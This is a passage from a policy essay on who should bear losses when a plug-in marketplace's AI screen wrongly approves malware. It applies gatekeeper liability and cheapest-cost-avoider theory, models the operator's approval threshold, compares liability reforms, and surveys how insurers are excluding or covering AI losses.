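A jury assigns fault by looking back at how people behaved, while scholars of law and economics more often consider which rule would reduce future harm at the lowest cost. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) considers when the law should hold someone liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. Its gatekeepers include accountants and lawyers, who can stop a client's fraud by refusing to cooperate.

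Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoers, and gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to stop them. Gatekeepers must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, which they can't if wrongdoers go elsewhere. Finally, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A thief using a false name easily meets the first condition. The third is less certain. He can offer his plug-in on his own website, but there he would have no badge and probably far fewer victims. The fourth has become easier to meet. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that policing bad actors seemed impractical in the internet's early years but that automated monitoring has changed this. Facebook, for example, disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely by automated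 means.

Guido Calabresi proposed a related test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents, of preventing them and of running the legal system. He therefore argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, even though that may not be the party who most deserves blame. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test so that the loss falls on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison.

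The initial liability rule matters here because the patients can't negotiate with a marketplace they have never heard of. If everyone could bargain at no cost, the rule would matter much less. The economist Ronald Coase illustrated this with a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. Whoever is liable, the two can agree to build a fence if it costs less than the damage. Technology Policy Institute's *Stan Besen & Phil Verveer on a Coasian Approach to Section 230* treats content moderation as the equivalent of the fence.

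The cheapest cost avoider also depends on which of the four causes led to the false approval:

| Cause | Who could usually prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is outside the screen's rules | Operator | Rewrite the rules when victims or police report a gap |
| Ordinary classification error | Supplier for a weakness shared by many customers, operator for errors specific to its own store | Retrain the model, or test it on known cases |
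| Deception, including changes after approval | Submitter, or the operator if the law can't reach the submitter | Verify identities and screen every update |
| A threshold that lets too much through | Operator | Estimate the extra harm before loosening it |

Users are poorly placed to screen plug-ins because each of them would have to repeat the same check. If 200 people spend ten minutes examining one plug-in, they spend about 33 hours in total. An analyst at the marketplace could study it for two hours and protect them all. Users are better placed to limit how much they lose. The architect could have required a second person to approve large bank transfers, and the dental practice could have kept backups of its records. This supports making users bear some of the loss when they skip a simple precaution, but it is a weak reason to blame them for failing to find hidden malware.

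### How the operator's share changes the cut-off

Suppose an operator gains B from approving a harmless submission. A harmful one causes harm H, of which the operator expects to pay a share s. If p is the probability that a submission is harmful, approving it brings an expected gain of (1 − p)B and an expected cost of psH. An operator that cares only about money approves it when the gain is larger, which happens when

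p < B / (B + sH).

With B at $10 and H at $10,000, an operator that pays for all the harm approves submissions with a risk below about 0.1%. The cut-off rises to 1% if it pays for a tenth of the harm, and to 9% if it pays for a hundredth.

Suppose a plug-in has a 5% chance of being harmful, and approving it causes expected harm of $500. An operator that pays a hundredth of the harm expects to lose $5 and gain $9.50 by approving it, so it does so even if its screen has estimated the risk perfectly.

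The architect's loss gives similar results. At the same gain of $10, the $100 cap would produce a cut-off of 9%. If the marketplace owed only its own $25,000 share, the cut-off would be 0.04%, and joint and several liability would lower it to about 0.01%. These figures assume that she sues and wins. If only one victim in 100 claims, an operator that is legally liable for the whole loss has an effective share of 0.01. Punitive damages can partly make up for this, though in practice they depend on how badly the defendant behaved.

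The operator may also earn money from harmful submissions, as Meta did from scam advertisements. If it earned $10 from each harmful submission too, its cut-off at a share of 0.01 would rise from 9% to 10%. If the damages it expected to pay for a harmful submission fell below $10, it would profit from approving everything.

However, an operator that must pay for all the harm may reject plug-ins that are worth approving. Suppose a harmless plug-in is worth $100, with $10 going to the operator and $90 to the developer and users, and a harmful one causes $10,000 of harm. The best cut-off for everyone together is then a risk of $100 / ($100 + $10,000), or about 1%. A fully liable operator would use 0.1%. It would reject a plug-in with a 0.5% risk, although the expected benefit of $99.50 is nearly twice the expected harm of $50. In this simple model, the operator makes the right decision if it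 bears the same share of the harm as it gets of the benefit, here a tenth.

### What the formula leaves out

**Reputation.** A scandal can cost the operator future customers. If each false approval costs it $1,000 in lost business, the cut-off at a share of 0.01 falls from 9% to 0.9%. Spier and Van Loo doubt that the threat of lost business is strong enough in general. Users often can't tell how safe a platform is, fake reviews distort what they learn, and many victims were never customers. A platform that wants to grow may also cater to potential users, who may care less about safety than existing ones.

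The formula treats H as fixed, but the expected harm depends on how careful users are after approval. It rises if a badge makes them check less and falls if they keep regular backups.

**Investment in the screen.** The operator can also spend money to find more of the harmful submissions. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, built a mathematical model of this decision. In simplified notation, let λ be the share of firms on a platform that are harmful and e the share of those that the platform detects and blocks. The platform charges each firm a fee f and expects to pay damages L for each harmful firm it misses. The part of its profit that depends on detection is

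λ(1 − e)(f − L) − c(e),

where c(e) is the cost of detection. More detection is profitable only while λ(L − f) exceeds the cost of the next improvement. If the platform pays no damages, every thief it blocks costs it a fee, so it has no financial reason to look for them.

Hua and Spier conclude that platform liability is unnecessary if harmful firms can pay for all the harm they cause, because their own liability is enough to deter them. Platform liability becomes useful when those firms are "judgment-proof", meaning they have too little money for a court award to affect them. Even then, the best level of platform liability may be less than the harm the firms can't pay for, because a platform facing the full amount could spend too much on detection. One reason is that the model counts the harmful firms' own gains as a benefit to society, which makes sense for a firm selling a cheap but risky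 toy, but hardly for one stealing passwords.

The case for liability is weaker where users choose each transaction, as they do in a shop. Buyers who fear bad products will pay less, which gives the platform its own reason to screen. Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary and may be harmful if users can observe the platform's efforts and bear all the harm themselves. The plug-in marketplace meets neither condition, since the bookkeeper can't see how carefully the company screens and much of the harm falls on patients.

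### Objections to making operators pay

The most serious objection is over-blocking. Operators usually receive only part of a submission's benefit, so they will reject too much if they have to pay for all the harm. Hua and Spier reach a different conclusion in an extension of their model, where the possibility of wrongly blocking safe firms raises the best level of liability or leaves it unchanged. But their platform can capture much of the safe firms' benefit through its fees, so it loses money when it blocks them. That fits a store with high commissions better than one that mostly offers free plug-ins. For the free marketplace, over-blocking is a good reason to make the operator liable for only part of the harm, but not to cap its liability at $100.

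Small and new submitters would suffer most. Suppose the screen estimates a 0.05% risk for established developers but 0.5% for newcomers, because it has less data on them. A cut-off of 0.1% would exclude every newcomer, including the honest ones. But an operator can approve a submission with restrictions. If a newcomer's plug-in could not read files outside its own folder, the potential harm might fall from $10,000 to $500. A fully liable operator's cut-off would then rise to about 2%, which is high enough to admit the newcomers.

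Compensation might also make users careless, but the architect would still have reason to take care. She loses 15% under the rules that compare fault, and getting the other $85,000 would take her months of worry and paperwork. Spier and Van Loo suggest requiring the platform to prove that a user could have prevented the harm. She would then lose money for ignoring her bank's warning but not for failing to analyse the plug-in's code.

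Free screening could disappear as well. PyPI's maintainers already have very little time for alerts, and a single large claim could lead a service like theirs to stop screening or close. A legislature could exempt non-commercial services, as the EU's product liability directive does for non-commercial open-source software. The objection is weaker for a business that uses its screening to attract paying customers. If every loss in the earlier example were $300 and the marketplace compensated all 10,000 people who installed harmful plug-ins, it would pay $3 million, or about 15 cents for each of the 19.4 million installations of approved plug-ins, before legal and administrative costs.

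Business groups argue more broadly that liability discourages innovation. In the Tesla appeal, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla added one safety technology and the jury punished it for not adding more, even though no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. A marketplace could similarly complain that a store that does no screening faces fewer claims. The groups behind the brief include insurers and online businesses, which have an interest in lower damages. There is also evidence against the general claim. Spier and Van Loo cite a 2017 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that high liability encouraged more innovation in medical devices, on average, than it discouraged. Doctors worried about lawsuits had created demand for new technology.

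Whether liability prevents much harm is less certain than its supporters suggest. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that market pressure and regulation already make many widely sold products safe, so lawsuits may add large costs for little benefit. Studies of aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines found no clear link between product liability and accident rates. Spier and Van Loo reply that online platforms have no strong safety regulator and often harm outsiders. They also note that other changes over the same period make the older studies hard to interpret. None of this research measured whether liability improves AI screening.

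### Four possible reforms

**Strict liability** would make the marketplace pay for every false approval that causes harm, even if it had been careful. The patient would not need the screen's risk score or the managers' emails to prove carelessness, and the company would benefit from any precaution that worked, including those a court would never have thought to demand. But over-blocking would be at its worst. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that strict liability and negligence can both lead platforms to take efficient precautions, and that which works better depends partly on how the platform charges its users.

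**Negligence with a safe harbour** would protect an operator from claims over ordinary misses if an independent auditor had approved its screening. This would give companies more certainty and small operators a standard to follow. A private version already exists for AI agents. The insurance start-up AIUC combines a standard with audits that include attempts to make agents leak data or act dangerously, then sets insurance prices based on the results (Fortune, 2025).

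The safe harbour would work only as well as the audit. An auditor who relied on laboratory tests would have overrated the PyPI detector, which missed far more malicious packages on the live feed. The marketplace could also pass an audit and then loosen its threshold. A sensible safe harbour would therefore require regular tests on live submissions and end if the operator changed the threshold without a new test. Hua and Spier doubt that regulators could write one safety standard for such different platforms, but an audit could instead check whether each operator meets its published miss rate.

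**Liability limited to advertised safety** would make the marketplace pay only when its claims about screening were false or careless. Of the four, it is closest to current American law, and it discourages misleading badges without penalising anyone for screening. But a company could avoid liability by making no claims about its screening, and the patients, who never saw the badge, might still receive nothing.

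**A compensation fund** could pay victims quickly without a court having to divide the fault. The United States pays for many vaccine injuries this way, through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Under a related UK rule in force since October 2024, payment firms must refund most people tricked into making bank transfers to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. A plug-in fund would do little to improve screening if every marketplace paid the same levy. To improve it, the fund would have to charge more to marketplaces that approve more harmful submissions, and it would need good records to measure that.

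For a large commercial marketplace, this evidence probably best supports a negligence rule with a demanding safe harbour, combined with full liability for false claims about screening. The operator would still have a reason to set its screening threshold carefully, but would not have to pay for the harm from every cleverly disguised listing. Some blameless victims would go uncompensated under this rule, and a small fund could cover their losses.

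### How insurers treat AI losses

Until recently, many businesses had insurance for AI losses because their policies didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies, and are now doing much the same with AI.

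In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes a business's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes products and completed work cover for bodily injury and property damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

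Two marketplaces that made the same false approval could have different cover if they used different kinds of model, because of how the exclusion defines generative AI. As Lyons describes it, the definition covers a trained system that can create "content or responses", including text and code. A language model that reads a plug-in and writes "safe" clearly fits that definition. An older classifier that produces only a risk score might not, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response. The exclusion would matter most for the injured patient's claim, since general liability policies mainly cover physical injury and damage. Claims over stolen money are more likely to fall under cyber or professional liability insurance.

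The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, including claims that a policyholder failed to identify content someone else made with it. Berkley, AIG and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI claims, according to S&P Global, which cites the Financial Times. In July, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the standard exclusions, and the lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that some might prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium.

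Insurers worry particularly about many losses at once. A careless human reviewer makes mistakes one at a time, but one badly adjusted AI system can approve an entire faulty production run, as Lyons points out. Similarly, a supplier's weak model could affect every marketplace that licenses it. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report that compares this risk to terrorism after 11 September 2001. The attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, which led insurers to restrict cover until governments agreed to share the risk. Critics pointed out that AIUC, which was involved in the report, sells specialist AI insurance.

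Insurance has already failed to cover some AI-related losses in full. In Gallagher Re's AI Adoption and Risk Survey, 20% of the insurance professionals who responded knew of a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

Businesses can now buy insurance specifically for AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three products. Munich Re's aiSure guarantees an AI system's performance, Armilla requires ongoing checks of the model's quality, and Testudo covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. In January, Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million for each organisation. A performance guarantee could suit the marketplace if it paid out when the screen's miss rate rose above an agreed level, although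 someone would have to measure that rate.

Insurance also changes the operator's incentives. If the marketplace pays the same premium whatever its threshold, a policy that covers its damages brings its share of the harm back towards zero. An insurer can restore much of the incentive to screen carefully by testing the screen and charging more for a high miss rate. It can also demand logs that an individual victim would struggle to obtain. If the policy excludes those damages, the operator bears the full risk, but a small marketplace may not have enough money to pay the patient.
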